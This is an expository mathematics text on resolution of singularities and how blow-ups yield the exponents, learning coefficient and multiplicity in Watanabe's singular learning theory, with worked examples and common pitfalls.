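The map g is not unique, because one can always add an unnecessary blow-up. For K = a²b² with a uniform prior, such a blow-up at the origin gives K = u⁴v² and volume factor |u|, so k = (2,1) and h = (1,0). The exponents have changed, but both ratios equal 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2 as before. λ and m don't depend on g because, as Watanabe explains, the prior probability of the region K < t is proportional to t^λ(−log t)^(m−1) as t → 0, and that region is defined without g.

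The theorem also gives no bound on the work needed to find g. Finitely many blow-ups are enough over a compact set, but the number of blow-ups and charts can be large. Blowing up a point in ten dimensions produces ten charts, and if every chart needed two more rounds of such blow-ups, there would be a thousand. Lin points out that general algorithms exist for any analytic function but can require a lot of computation for functions that are not polynomials, and K is usually not a polynomial.

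Often a complete resolution is unnecessary. The NIPS 2000 paper uses partial ones to bound λ for neural networks. Consider a network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output, so that it has 5 output weights and 55 inner weights and biases, and let the true function be zero. The network function is linear in the output weights, so K is quadratic in them. One chart of a blow-up in these 5 weights takes out a common factor α. The result is K = α²H₁ with H₁ analytic, and the volume factor is |α|⁴. On a bounded region H₁ is at most some constant C, hence

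∫ exp(−nK) φ dw ≥ constant · ∫ exp(−nCα²) |α|⁴ dα,

and the right-hand side decays like n^(−5/2). So λ ≤ 5/2, whereas d/2 = 30. H₁ may be as complicated as it likes, since the argument never resolves it. For a lower bound on λ one has to know where H₁ vanishes.

### The version taught in geometry courses

Most accounts of the theorem describe a weaker result. Chang (2026), in *Heisuke Hironaka, Groundbreaking Mathematician, Is Dead at 94*, recalls Hironaka's own picture of a roller coaster whose track is smooth but whose shadow on the ground may have crossings and cusps. Resolving the singular shadow means finding the smooth track above it. Mathematically, for every singular variety Y (a variety is a set defined by polynomial equations), there is a smooth variety with a proper map onto Y that is an isomorphism over the smooth part of Y.

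This is not enough for Watanabe, because it concerns only the zero set and not how K behaves around it. The functions a² + b² and a⁴ + b² have the same zero set, a single point, which needs no resolution. Yet with a uniform prior, λ is 1 for the first and 3/4 for the second. The marginal likelihood is an integral over a d-dimensional region. The zero set has volume zero, and a smooth replacement for it does not provide coordinates on that region.

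Embedded resolution comes closer. Here one changes the surrounding space as well, until the zero set consists of smooth pieces that cross like coordinate hyperplanes. Bierstone and Milman (1999), in *Resolution of Singularities*, start with the cone x² − y² − z² = 0, which has a singular vertex. The substitution x = u, y = uv, z = uw turns the left-hand side into

u²(1 − v² − w²).

The plane u = 0 is the exceptional hypersurface, which g collapses onto the vertex. The other factor defines the strict transform, which is what remains of the original surface and is a cylinder here. The cylinder and the plane meet transversally, so u and t = 1 − v² − w² can serve as two of the three coordinates, and in these coordinates the function is the monomial u²t.

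Their next example shows what goes wrong if one stops as soon as the surface is smooth. The surface z³ − x²yz − x⁴ = 0 is singular along the y-axis. After the substitution x = u, y = v, z = uw, its equation becomes

u³(w³ − vw − u) = 0.

The strict transform u = w³ − vw is the graph of a function, so it is smooth, and the singularity is resolved in the roller-coaster sense. But the gradients of u and w³ − vw − u are parallel at the origin, so the two factors cannot both be coordinates there. Their product is therefore not a monomial, and further blow-ups are needed.

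Włodarczyk's *Simple Hironaka Resolution in Characteristic Zero* orders the versions of the theorem by strength. The strongest is principalization, after which the pulled-back ideal is generated in each chart by a single monomial, up to a unit. Embedded resolution follows from principalization, and the smooth-variety version follows from embedded resolution. For the ideal generated by the single function K, principalization means that K(g(u)) is a monomial times a unit. Hironaka's lecture abstract, *How to Resolve Singularities?*, also describes the aim as making a polynomial into "monomials in local coordinates everywhere". Work on real analytic functions relies on this form too. For example, *On almost Blow-analytic equivalence* (2008) applies it to Nash functions, analytic functions that satisfy a polynomial equation.

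### Normal crossing at every optimal parameter

Watanabe's proofs require K to be in normal crossing form at every optimal parameter, even where the zero set is not singular, although the name "resolution of singularities" suggests that only singular points need attention. Four functions of two parameters show that needing a blow-up is also not equivalent to being singular, in either sense of the word.

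| K near the origin | Zero set | Statistical case | Blow-up needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | a point (smooth) | regular | yes |
| (b − a²)² | a parabola (smooth) | singular | no |
| a²b² | a cross (singular) | singular | no |
| (b² − a³)² | a cusp (singular) | singular | yes |

Even in the regular case of classical statistics, where the function is a sum of squares w₁² + … + w_d², it is not a monomial. The substitution w₁ = u₁, w_j = u₁u_j for j > 1 turns it into u₁² times a unit, with volume factor |u₁|^(d−1). Hence λ = ((d − 1) + 1)/2 = d/2, the coefficient of log n in BIC.

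### From Newton to Atiyah

Bierstone and Milman trace the problem of resolving singularities back to Newton's work on plane curves. In the 1870s Max Noether resolved curves by repeatedly blowing up points, and in the 1930s Robert Walker and Oscar Zariski gave the first proofs for whole algebraic surfaces. Zariski then allowed blow-ups along curves as well as points, which led in 1944 to a result for three-dimensional varieties. Hironaka, who completed a doctorate under Zariski at Harvard in 1960, proved resolution in every dimension in 1964, for varieties over fields such as the real or complex numbers. The paper takes up more than 200 pages of the *Annals of Mathematics* and includes the real analytic case, which is used in singular learning theory. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *In Memory of Professor Emeritus Heisuke Hironaka* records that this work earned Hironaka the Fields Medal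 in 1970.

Michael Atiyah brought the theorem into analysis that same year in *Resolution of Singularities and Division of Distributions*. He wanted to extend the integral of |f|^s times a test function to complex values of s where it does not converge. In normal crossing coordinates f is a monomial up to a unit, so the problem reduces to integrals of powers of single variables, whose poles are easy to find. Watanabe cites this paper for the corresponding step in learning theory, with K in place of f and the prior in place of the test function. Statisticians thus received the theorem as a statement about functions, already used to evaluate integrals.

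Modern proofs are far shorter than Hironaka's and follow a common plan. The order of a function at a point is the degree of the lowest term in its Taylor series there. Suppose the largest order is μ. Near a point of order μ, some derivative of order μ − 1 has a nonzero linear term, so its zero set is a smooth hypersurface that contains all nearby points of order μ. After each permitted blow-up, the hypersurface still contains the points of order μ that remain. Restricting suitable Taylor coefficients to it gives a problem in one fewer variable, which can be solved by induction on the dimension. The blow-ups that solve this problem also reduce the maximal order of the original function. The proof divides out the exceptional coordinates along the way and repeats the process until only a unit is left. The hypersurface is not unique, so the main difficulty is making the choices near different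 points fit together. Bierstone and Milman do this with an invariant, a finite sequence of numbers attached to each point, which also counts the exceptional hypersurfaces from earlier blow-ups. Włodarczyk first modifies the ideal so that all choices of hypersurface lead to equivalent problems, and gives the whole proof in under thirty pages. That paper treats algebraic varieties and leaves analytic spaces to a separate paper, whereas Bierstone and Milman cover real analytic functions directly.

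### The theorem as a black box

Readers can follow Watanabe without understanding any of this. The theorem supplies his proofs with an analytic map g, finitely many charts, and two lists of exponents in each chart. The proofs do not depend on where the blow-ups were centred, how many there were or why the process stopped, so they remain valid if g comes from another source. Watanabe mentions one such source, toric modification, which builds g from the exponents in the power series of K when K's Newton diagram satisfies a nondegeneracy condition.

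Watanabe's web page *singular learning theory* lists zeta functions, Schwartz distributions, state density functions, partition functions and empirical process theory as the stages between the resolution theorem and the free energy. These belong to analysis and probability, where a statistician's time is better spent.

Geometers treat Hironaka's original argument in much the same way. Bierstone and Milman write that "only a handful of mathematicians have fully understood it", and that they are not among that handful. The same paper contains their own proof for hypersurfaces, so a user of the theorem does not depend on one very long argument that few people have checked.

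Watanabe's full expansion of the log marginal likelihood requires the resolution map g to exist, though a reader can skip the details of how g is constructed. Lin remarks that the expansion does not need resolution, and that the map matters only for computing λ and m. This is right for the λ log n and log log n terms, which Watanabe's 1999 papers obtained from the b-function, but it is too strong for the full result. The expansion that Lin quotes ends in a random term that depends on the fluctuation ξₙ, and Lin defines ξₙ on the manifold M, after g has made the log density ratio divisible by u^k. Without g there is no such function on the zero set, and so no limit for the remainder.

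## Doing a blow-up by hand

Finding the exponents k and h for a particular model usually requires constructing the resolution map g. The standard tool is the blow-up, which in coordinates means replacing some variables with products. In the examples below, x, y and z are parameters, not data.

### Points with directions

The blow-up of the plane at the origin is the set of pairs (p, ℓ), where p is a point of the plane and ℓ is a line through the origin that contains p. A point other than the origin lies on only one such line, so it appears in exactly one pair. The origin lies on all of them, so its pairs form a projective line, called the exceptional curve. The map g sends (p, ℓ) to p. It is one-to-one except on the exceptional curve, which it collapses to the origin.

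The two charts of the projective line give two charts of this surface. In one, p = (x, xv), where v is the slope of ℓ. In the other, p = (sy, y), where s is the inverse slope. Most authors reuse the old letters for the new coordinates and write

x-chart: (x, y) ↦ (x, xy), with Jacobian determinant x,

y-chart: (x, y) ↦ (xy, y), with Jacobian determinant y.

In the x-chart, every y in the function becomes xy. The exceptional curve is the line x = 0 in the x-chart and y = 0 in the y-chart. A point (x, y) of the x-chart with y ≠ 0 is the point (1/y, xy) of the y-chart.

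The Jacobian measures how much g shrinks area near the exceptional curve. The x-chart map sends the rectangle 0 ≤ x ≤ ε, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, which has area ε, to a triangle with a vertex at the origin and area ε²/2.

Lines through the origin come apart, because the line y = cx becomes the horizontal line y = c in the x-chart. For a general function f, let μ be its order at the origin, and write f = f_μ + f_(μ+1) + …, where each f_j collects the terms of degree j. Then

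f(x, xy) = x^μ [ f_μ(1, y) + x f_(μ+1)(1, y) + … ].

On the exceptional line x = 0, the bracket equals f_μ(1, y). It is therefore a unit near every point of the line except the real roots of f_μ(1, y), so only these roots need a closer look. At a simple root, the bracket has a nonzero derivative in y, so x and the bracket can serve as local coordinates and f is in normal crossing form. A multiple root may require more work. The y-chart adds only the vertical direction, which is the point x = 0 on its exceptional line.

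Take the function xy(x + y), whose zero set is three lines through the origin. Fadinger-Held and Windisch compute its blow-up in the x-chart as x³y(1 + y), which has simple roots on the exceptional line at y = 0 and y = −1. The original line x = 0 crosses the exceptional line in the y-chart. So one blow-up replaces the triple intersection with three ordinary crossings. If K is the square of this function, each crossing has k = (3,1) and h = (1,0), with the exceptional coordinate listed first.

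### Blowing up along a subspace

In more than two dimensions, the set we blow up, called the centre, can be larger than a point. Let the centre be the subspace x₁ = … = x_r = 0 of d-dimensional space, with r ≥ 2. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Blow up algebra* describes splitting the space near the centre into a product of the centre and a transversal slice. Each slice meets the centre in one point, and blowing up that point in every slice gives the blow-up along the centre.

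There are r charts, one for each coordinate that vanishes on the centre. In the x_i-chart, we replace x_j with x_j x_i for every j ≤ r other than i, and leave the other coordinates unchanged. The matrix of derivatives is triangular after reordering the coordinates. Its diagonal contains x_i in r − 1 places and 1 elsewhere, so the Jacobian determinant is x_i^(r−1).

These formulas also describe blow-ups along curved centres. By the inverse function theorem, a smooth centre becomes a coordinate subspace in suitable local coordinates. (One can also blow up along an ideal, which a later section takes up.)

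An appendix of *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) works through K = (x² + y²)z². Its first chart replaces y with xy and leaves z alone, which gives

x²z²(1 + y²), with Jacobian x,

so k = (1,0,1) and h = (1,0,0). The chart with x and y exchanged looks the same. The text describes this step as replacing the point (0,0,0), but the substitution has r = 2 and blows up the whole z-axis.

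The difference matters because blowing up the origin does not work. With r = 3, the z-chart replaces x with xz and y with yz, and K becomes z⁴(x² + y²). The factor x² + y² remains, and each further blow-up of the origin in this chart only raises the power of z by 2. K is not in normal crossing form at any point of the z-axis, since near (0,0,c) it behaves like c²(x² + y²), and blowing up points never removes the whole line of such points.

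### The procedure

For most examples in learning theory, a hand computation follows these steps.

1. Simplify the function by an analytic change of coordinates.
2. Choose a centre inside the zero set, passing through points where normal crossing fails, and take coordinates in which it is x₁ = … = x_r = 0.
3. Substitute in all r charts, and factor out the highest possible power of x_i in the x_i-chart.
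4. Substitute into the Jacobian from the earlier steps as well, and multiply it by x_i^(r−1).
5. In each chart, test for normal crossing at every point that g sends to the centre.
6. Wherever the test fails, start again with the new function and the accumulated Jacobian.

Simplifying first can remove the need for a blow-up. Fadinger-Held and Windisch study the error made by averaging two fuel-consumption ratios, x₁/y₁ and x₂/y₂, instead of dividing total distance by total petrol. After clearing denominators, the error is

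(y₂ − y₁)(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁).

Their proof blows up the set where x₁ = x₂ and y₁ = y₂, but this is unnecessary at points in the set with positive entries. The two factors have linearly independent gradients at these points, so they can serve as local coordinates, and the function is already a product of two coordinates.

The centre must lie inside the zero set because g has to be one-to-one everywhere else. The blow-up must also keep the Jacobian a monomial times a unit. Suppose the Jacobian so far is x, in three dimensions, and we blow up along the parabola x = y², z = 0. With s = x − y² as a coordinate, the Jacobian is s + y², and in the s-chart it becomes s(s + y²). The two factors vanish on surfaces that are tangent where s = y = 0, so the Jacobian is no longer a monomial times a unit. We avoid this by choosing coordinates in which the centre is a coordinate subspace and every earlier exceptional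 hypersurface is a coordinate hyperplane.

No simple rule for choosing centres works in every case. For a sum of two monomials, an obvious candidate is to factor out what they have in common, take the variable with the lowest exponent in each remaining monomial, and blow up where both variables are zero. Hirose (2023), in *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, reports that this need not stop. For example, let K = x⁶ + y⁴z⁶. The rule selects x and y, and the y-chart gives

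y⁴(x⁶y² + z⁶).

It then selects y and z, and in the y-chart the bracket becomes y²(x⁶ + y⁴z⁶), which contains the original function again. Selecting x and z, which have the highest exponents, works better here. In the x-chart K is x⁶ times the unit 1 + y⁴z⁶, and in the z-chart it is z⁶(x⁶ + y⁴), whose bracket has only two variables. Hirose proves that a modified form of the highest-exponent rule always stops for non-negative sums of two monomials. Finding a resolution remains hard for functions with more structure, so the two-parameter algorithm in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) avoids blow-ups.

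Once the centre is fixed, the exponents follow by addition. Suppose that the function is a monomial with exponents c₁, …, c_d times a leftover factor F, that the Jacobian has exponents h₁, …, h_d, and that F vanishes to order μ along the centre. In the x_i-chart, the new exponents of x_i are

c₁ + … + c_r + μ for the function, and h₁ + … + h_r + r − 1 for the Jacobian.

All other exponents stay the same. Hirose writes the substitution as a matrix because a blow-up along a coordinate subspace acts linearly on the logarithms of the coordinates.

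For the test in step 5, one can work with the log density ratio instead of K. A lemma in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) splits the coordinates of a chart into two groups, u and v, and supposes that f is a monomial in u and v times a leftover factor. If, with u = 0, this factor is a nonzero random variable for every v in the compact range that the chart has to cover, then K has normal crossing form there. Checking only v = 0 is not enough. In the earlier regression example,

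f = ab(½abx² − xy),

where x and y are data again. On the cross ab = 0 the leftover factor is −xy, which is not identically zero, so the lemma applies.

### The cusp

Let f = x² − y³ and K = f². Since K = u^(2k), the exponents of f are the entries of k. The curve f = 0 has the parametrisation (t³, t²) and leaves the origin in the direction of the y-axis.

Blow up the origin. In the x-chart, f becomes

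x²(1 − xy³), with Jacobian x.

On the exceptional line x = 0, the bracket equals 1, so normal crossing holds at every point above the origin. In the y-chart, f becomes

y²(x² − y), with Jacobian y.

The strict transform is the parabola y = x², which is smooth because the blow-up has added the direction as a new coordinate. Along the cusp, this coordinate is x/y = t, so the curve in the blow-up has the parametrisation (t³, t², t). Its derivative is never zero, so the curve's singularity is resolved.

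As a resolution of the function it is not, because the parabola is tangent to the exceptional line y = 0 at the chart's origin. Everywhere else on the exceptional line the bracket is nonzero, so only this point needs another blow-up. The y-chart of the second blow-up replaces x with xy and gives

y³(x²y − 1), with Jacobian y · y = y².

The bracket is −1 on the line y = 0, so this chart is finished. The x-chart replaces y with xy and gives

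x³y²(x − y), with Jacobian xy · x = x²y.

Here the line x = 0 is the new exceptional curve, y = 0 is the old one, and x = y is the strict transform. All three pass through the origin in different directions, so no two are tangent any longer, but three lines through a point of the plane are not a normal crossing.

The third blow-up, at this point, separates them. Its x-chart gives

x⁶y²(1 − y), with Jacobian x² · xy · x = x⁴y,

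and its y-chart gives

x³y⁶(x − 1), with Jacobian x²y² · y · y = x²y⁴.

The addition rule gives the same exponents for the exceptional coordinate, 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 for f and 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for the Jacobian. The brackets vanish at y = 1 in one chart and at x = 1 in the other. These are the same point on the exceptional curve, and the strict transform crosses the curve transversally there. Taking 1 − y as a coordinate at that point gives k = (6,1) and h = (4,0).

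In the table, "y, x, x" means the y-chart of the first blow-up, then the x-charts of the second and third. The exponents are those at the chart's origin.

| Chart | Original (x, y) | x² − y³ becomes | Jacobian | k | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (x, xy) | x²(1 − xy³) | x | (2,0) | (1,0) |
| y, y | (xy², y) | y³(x²y − 1) | y² | (0,3) | (0,2) |
| y, x, x | (x³y, x²y) | x⁶y²(1 − y) | x⁴y | (6,2) | (4,1) |
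| y, x, y | (x²y³, xy²) | x³y⁶(x − 1) | x²y⁴ | (3,6) | (2,4) |

In the table, the exceptional curves of the three blow-ups have the pairs (k_j, h_j) = (2,1), (3,2) and (6,4), in that order. The strict transform has the pair (1,0), as does any smooth part of the curve f = 0.

The powers in the "y, x, x" row show why three blow-ups were necessary. Setting x = u³v and y = u²v makes both x² and y³ divisible by u⁶, so neither term dominates as u → 0. An ordinary blow-up gives x and y equal powers of the exceptional coordinate, so reaching the ratio 3 : 2 takes several blow-ups. Hirose also discusses weighted blow-ups, which assign unequal powers in one step.

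### Sums of squares and unequal powers

In the previous section, one blow-up at the origin resolved K = x₁² + … + x_d². The leftover factor is at least 1 at every real point, so the test succeeds on the whole exceptional hypersurface. All d charts look the same because exchanging coordinates leaves K unchanged.

Real coordinates are essential here. Fadinger-Held and Windisch point out that over the complex numbers x² + y² factors as (x + iy)(x − iy), which is already a product of two coordinates. Geometers often work over the complex numbers, so a resolution from their literature may not apply directly to the real case.

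They also record exponents differently. *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (2026) gives N = 2 and ν = 3 for the exceptional hypersurface of a single blow-up at the origin of three-dimensional space. Here N is the exponent of the function and ν is the Jacobian exponent plus one. These values agree with the case d = 3 above, where K contributes a factor of x_i² and the Jacobian is x_i². For a non-negative function K, N corresponds to 2k and ν to h + 1.

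When different coordinates enter K with different powers, one blow-up is not enough. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) resolves a statistical model whose K contains the terms x² + 8y⁴. If we keep only these terms, the x-chart gives x²(1 + 8x²y⁴) and is finished. The y-chart gives

y²(x² + 8y²), with Jacobian y,

where normal crossing fails only at the chart's origin. Blowing up that point finishes the job.

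| K | Chart | K becomes | Jacobian | k | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² + … + x_d² | x_i, for each i | x_i²(1 + sum of the other x_j²) | x_i^(d−1) | 1 for x_i, otherwise 0 | d − 1 for x_i, otherwise 0 |
| x² + 8y⁴ | x | x²(1 + 8x²y⁴) | x | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| x² + 8y⁴ | y, x | x⁴y²(1 + 8y²) | x²y | (2,1) | (2,1) |
| x² + 8y⁴ | y, y | y⁴(x² + 8) | y² | (0,2) | (0,2) |

*Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* extends this pattern to a family of models. Of the d₁ coordinates that vanish on the zero set, r have nonzero quadratic terms in K, and the others first contribute at degree 2m. The first centre is the subspace where all d₁ coordinates are zero. If the exceptional hypersurface is θ_i = 0, where θ_i is a coordinate without a quadratic term, the next centre is the subspace where θ_i and the r quadratic coordinates are zero. After m such blow-ups, counting the first, the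 addition rule gives θ_i the exponents k = m and h = d₁ − 1 + (m − 1)r. For x² + 8y⁴, d₁ = 2, r = 1 and m = 2, so k = h = 2, as in the last row of the table.

### A three-parameter example

Let the data be two independent normal variables with unit variance and means xy + z and xy², and let both true means be zero. Up to a factor ½,

K = (xy + z)² + x²y⁴.

Take z′ = xy + z as a coordinate in place of z. This change of coordinates has Jacobian 1 and is one-to-one everywhere, since z = z′ − xy. Dropping the prime, we have

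K = z² + x²y⁴.

The zero set consists of two lines in the plane z = 0, one with x = 0 and the other with y = 0. Away from the origin, K behaves like z² plus a multiple of x² near the line x = z = 0, a sum of two squares that needs one blow-up, and like z² plus a multiple of y⁴ near the line y = z = 0, which needs two. Three blow-ups are enough at the origin.

Start with the centre x = z = 0. The z-chart replaces x with xz and gives z²(1 + x²y⁴), with Jacobian z, and is finished. The x-chart replaces z with xz and gives

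x²(z² + y⁴), with Jacobian x.

The bracket no longer contains x, and we have already seen how to resolve it. Blow up along y = z = 0. The z-chart is finished after this step, and the y-chart gives

x²y²(z² + y²), with Jacobian xy.

A last blow-up along y = z = 0 completes the resolution.

| Chart | K becomes | Jacobian | k | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | z²(1 + x²y⁴) | z | (0,0,1) | (0,0,1) |
| x, z | x²z²(1 + y⁴z²) | xz | (1,0,1) | (1,0,1) |
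| x, y, z | x²y²z⁴(1 + y²) | xyz² | (1,1,2) | (1,1,2) |
| x, y, y | x²y⁴(1 + z²) | xy² | (1,2,0) | (1,2,0) |

Every leftover factor is at least 1, so normal crossing holds at every point of every chart. Composing the substitutions and then subtracting xy gives the map to the original parameters, which for the last row is (x, y, xy²z − xy).

The vectors k and h agree in every row because each centre has r = 2 and the leftover factor vanishes to order 2 along it. By the addition rule, each blow-up then adds 1 to the new coordinate's entry in both vectors. The vectors differ for the cusp, where the first blow-up already gives the pair (2,1).

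Without the substitution, the same centres lead to a trap. After blowing up x = z = 0 in the original coordinates, the x-chart has x²((y + z)² + y⁴). Blowing up y = z = 0 then gives, in the y-chart,

x²y²((1 + z)² + y²).

The bracket equals 1 at the chart's origin but vanishes at y = 0, z = −1 for every x, so the chart is not finished. Anyone who stops here never finds a coordinate with k = h = 2. To continue, one has to shift z by 1 and blow up again, which leads to the same table, so the number of blow-ups is the same with or without the early substitution. The early substitution avoids the search for such points and makes the units obvious. Without it, for example, the leftover factor in the z-chart of the first blow-up would be (1 + xy)² + x²y⁴, which is never zero, though this takes a moment to see.

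### Mistakes and how to detect them

The most common trap, which appeared in the last example, is testing only the chart's origin. You can avoid it by setting the exceptional coordinate to zero in the leftover factor and looking for real zeros in the remaining coordinates. These zeros can lie anywhere on the exceptional hypersurface, as the one at y = −1 did for the three lines.

Another mistake is to stop as soon as the zero set is smooth, as in the surface example of the previous section. For the cusp, this means stopping at y²(x² − y) and reading off the pairs (2,1) and (1,0) as if x² − y were a coordinate independent of y, which misses the pairs (3,2) and (6,4). The gradients of y and x² − y at the origin are (0,1) and (0,−1), which are parallel, so the two functions cannot be used together as coordinates there.

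The same check shows when tangent curves have been mistaken for a normal crossing. The function y² − x⁴ vanishes on the two tangent parabolas mentioned earlier, y = x² and y = −x². Its factors y − x² and y + x² can't be used as coordinates at the origin to get k = (1,1), because the determinant of their derivatives is −4x, which vanishes there. After one blow-up, the x-chart has x²(y − x)(y + x), which again gives three lines through a point. A second blow-up separates them, and its exceptional curve has the pair (4,2), which we would miss if we used the factors as coordinates.

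Dropping the earlier Jacobian leaves k correct and makes h too small. In the third blow-up of the cusp, someone who writes down only the new factor x instead of x⁴y gets h = (1,0) instead of (4,1). One way to notice is to compare charts. The line y = 0 in that chart is the exceptional curve of the first blow-up, which has h = 1 in the very first x-chart, so it cannot have h = 0 here. A more direct check is to differentiate the composite map. For (x³y, x²y), the determinant is

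3x²y · x² − x³ · 2xy = x⁴y.

Omitting a chart is most harmful when the other charts look simple. The first x-chart of the cusp has normal crossing form along its whole exceptional line, and a reader who considers no other chart finds only the pair (2,1). But the image of that chart contains no point of the y-axis except the origin, and the cusp is tangent to that axis at the origin. Leaving out a chart is safe only if symmetry makes it a copy of another one, as for the sum of squares. Counting the charts also helps catch omissions. A blow-up with r vanishing coordinates replaces one chart with r, so it adds r − 1 to the total. Three blow-ups with r = 2 give four charts, which is the number of rows in the tables for the cusp and for the three-parameter example.

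The computer algebra system Singular can check individual steps with the `blowUp` command in its resolution library. The manual's example is x² − y³ with the origin as centre. For each chart, the command returns the strict transform, the exceptional hypersurface and the substitution. In the y-chart of the cusp's first blow-up, the strict transform is the parabola, without the factor y². To get the exponents, you still have to substitute the returned map into the full function and compute the map's Jacobian.

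## First use of the theorem: from exponents to the learning coefficient

Watanabe's proofs first use the exponents k and h to determine how fast the integral ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw shrinks as n grows. The calculation uses the zeta function, a function of one complex variable. Apart from the substitution w = g(u), the calculation needs only integrals of powers.

### The zeta function

For a complex number z, define

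ζ(z) = ∫_W K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

K is bounded on W, so the integral converges whenever z has a positive real part. For negative z, K^z is infinite on the zero set, and convergence depends on how much prior probability lies close to that set. The learning coefficient λ is the value of s at which ∫ K^(−s) φ dw first becomes infinite as s increases, hence the word "threshold" in its other name, the real log canonical threshold.

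The simplest case is K = w² on [0,1] with a uniform prior. As *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2020) notes in its introductory example,

∫₀¹ w^(2z) dw = 1/(2z + 1).

The integral diverges when Re z ≤ −1/2, but the right-hand side is defined for every complex z except −1/2. Extending the integral by such a formula is called analytic continuation, and there is at most one way to do it. A pole of order m is a point a near which the continued function behaves like c/(z − a)^m with c ≠ 0. Here the only pole is −1/2, with order 1, so λ = 1/2.

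For a general K, substitute w = g(u) and split the integral among finitely many cubes with a partition of unity:

ζ(z) = Σ ∫ u^(2kz+h) b(u) du,

where the sum runs over the charts, each integral over [0,1]^d, and u^(2kz+h) stands for the product of the powers u_j^(2k_j z + h_j).

### Reading off λ and m

Suppose first that b = 1. The integral over a cube then splits into one-variable integrals, and the result is

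∏ 1/(2k_j z + h_j + 1).

A coordinate with k_j = 0 contributes only the constant 1/(h_j + 1). Every other coordinate contributes a pole at z = −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The largest pole of the product comes from the coordinate with the smallest ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and if several coordinates share that ratio, the order of the pole is their number. Taking all charts together gives

λ = the minimum of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all charts and coordinates,

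m = the largest number of coordinates in one chart that attain λ,

where the ratio counts as infinite if k_j = 0. The largest pole of ζ is −λ, and its order is m.

The last step holds because the leading poles of different charts cannot cancel in the sum. Near z = −λ, a chart that attains both λ and m contributes c/(z + λ)^m, where c is the product of 1/(2k_j) over the m minimal coordinates and 1/(h_j + 1 − 2k_jλ) over the others. All these factors are positive, so c is positive for every such chart.

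The coordinates that m counts must belong to the same chart, so the corresponding hypersurfaces meet. For K = w²(1 − w)² on [0,1], the points 0 and 1 both give the ratio 1/2, but they lie in different charts, so m = 1.

λ is the minimum of these ratios, so any one of them is an upper bound. This is why the partial resolution for neural networks gave a bound. *Asymptotic Accuracy of Bayes Estimation for Latent Variables with Redundancy* (2012) gets a bound the same way, from a single pole of ζ.

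### When b is not constant

In general b is a positive function, not a constant. On a cube it lies between two positive constants, so for real z > −λ the integral lies between two positive multiples of its value for b = 1. It therefore grows at the same rate as z approaches −λ, and both λ and m stay the same. (Weights from a partition of unity can vanish at the edge of a chart. Shaowei Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, chooses them to be positive at the centre of each chart, which is enough.)

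Watanabe's 2022 review uses a finer argument that also gives the coefficient of the leading term. Write u = (u_a, u_b), where u_a consists of the m coordinates that attain λ and u_b of the rest, and split

b(u) = b(0, u_b) + [b(u_a, u_b) − b(0, u_b)].

The first part does not involve u_a. Integrating over u_a gives a constant times 1/(z + λ)^m, and the remaining integral over u_b is finite and positive at z = −λ.

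The bracket vanishes when u_a = 0, so it is a sum of terms that each contain a factor u_j from u_a. That factor raises h_j by one and moves the pole of the j-th coordinate from −λ to −λ − 1/(2k_j). Each term then has at most m − 1 coordinates with a pole at −λ, so the remainder's pole there has order at most m − 1.

The review has a slip at this point. It says that the largest pole of the remainder is smaller than −λ "or its order is larger than m". The word should be "smaller". If the order could be larger, the remainder would dominate the main term and the formula for m would be wrong. For example, take K = u₁²u₂² on the unit square with b = 1 + u₁. The two parts of the integral are

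1/(2z + 1)² and 1/((2z + 2)(2z + 1)).

At z = −1/2 the main term has a pole of order 2 and the remainder has a pole of order 1.

To continue ζ further to the left, we replace b by a Taylor polynomial of high degree plus a remainder, and integrate the polynomial term by term. Each extra power of u_j adds one to h_j, so every pole of ζ has the form −(h_j + 1 + i)/(2k_j) with i = 0, 1, 2, …. All the poles are therefore negative rational numbers, so λ is rational, which is hard to see from the definition of ζ.

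### From the pole to the volume

Let V(t) be the prior probability of the region where K(w) < t, and let v(t) be its derivative, which Watanabe calls the state density function. The reviews write it as v(t) = ∫ δ(t − K(w)) φ(w) dw, where the Dirac delta δ picks out the parameters with K(w) = t. Grouping parameters by their value of K turns the d-dimensional integral for ζ into a one-dimensional one:

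ζ(z) = ∫ t^z v(t) dt.

This is the Mellin transform of v, and the proofs need only one formula about it:

∫₀¹ t^z · t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) dt = (m − 1)!/(z + λ)^m.

We can verify it by substituting t = e^(−s), which gives the integral of s^(m−1) e^(−(z+λ)s) over s > 0. So a pole of order m at −λ corresponds to a term t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) in v. Poles further to the left correspond to terms that are smaller as t → 0.

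If b = 1 in every chart, ζ is a rational function. Partial fractions split it into terms of the form c/(z + a)^i, and the formula converts each back into a term of v. David Kewei Lin does this in *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning* for a product of k coordinates on the unit cube, where ζ(z) = 1/(1 + z)^k and v(t) = (log 1/t)^(k−1)/(k − 1)!. For a general b, the inversion uses a contour integral, but the leading term has the same form.

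Integrating v from 0 to ε gives the volume law: as ε → 0,

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some positive constant C.

The case K = x²y² on the unit square, with a uniform prior, is simple enough to check without a zeta function. The condition K < ε means xy < √ε. For x below √ε every y is allowed, and for larger x the height is √ε/x, so the area is

√ε + ∫ √ε/x dx = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

where x runs from √ε to 1. At ε = 10⁻⁴ this is about 0.056. The exponents k = (1,1) and h = (0,0) give λ = 1/2 and m = 2, in agreement with the power √ε and the single logarithm. The constant agrees too. Here ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)², which is ¼/(z + ½)², so v(t) = ¼ t^(−1/2) log(1/t), and its integral is exactly the area above.

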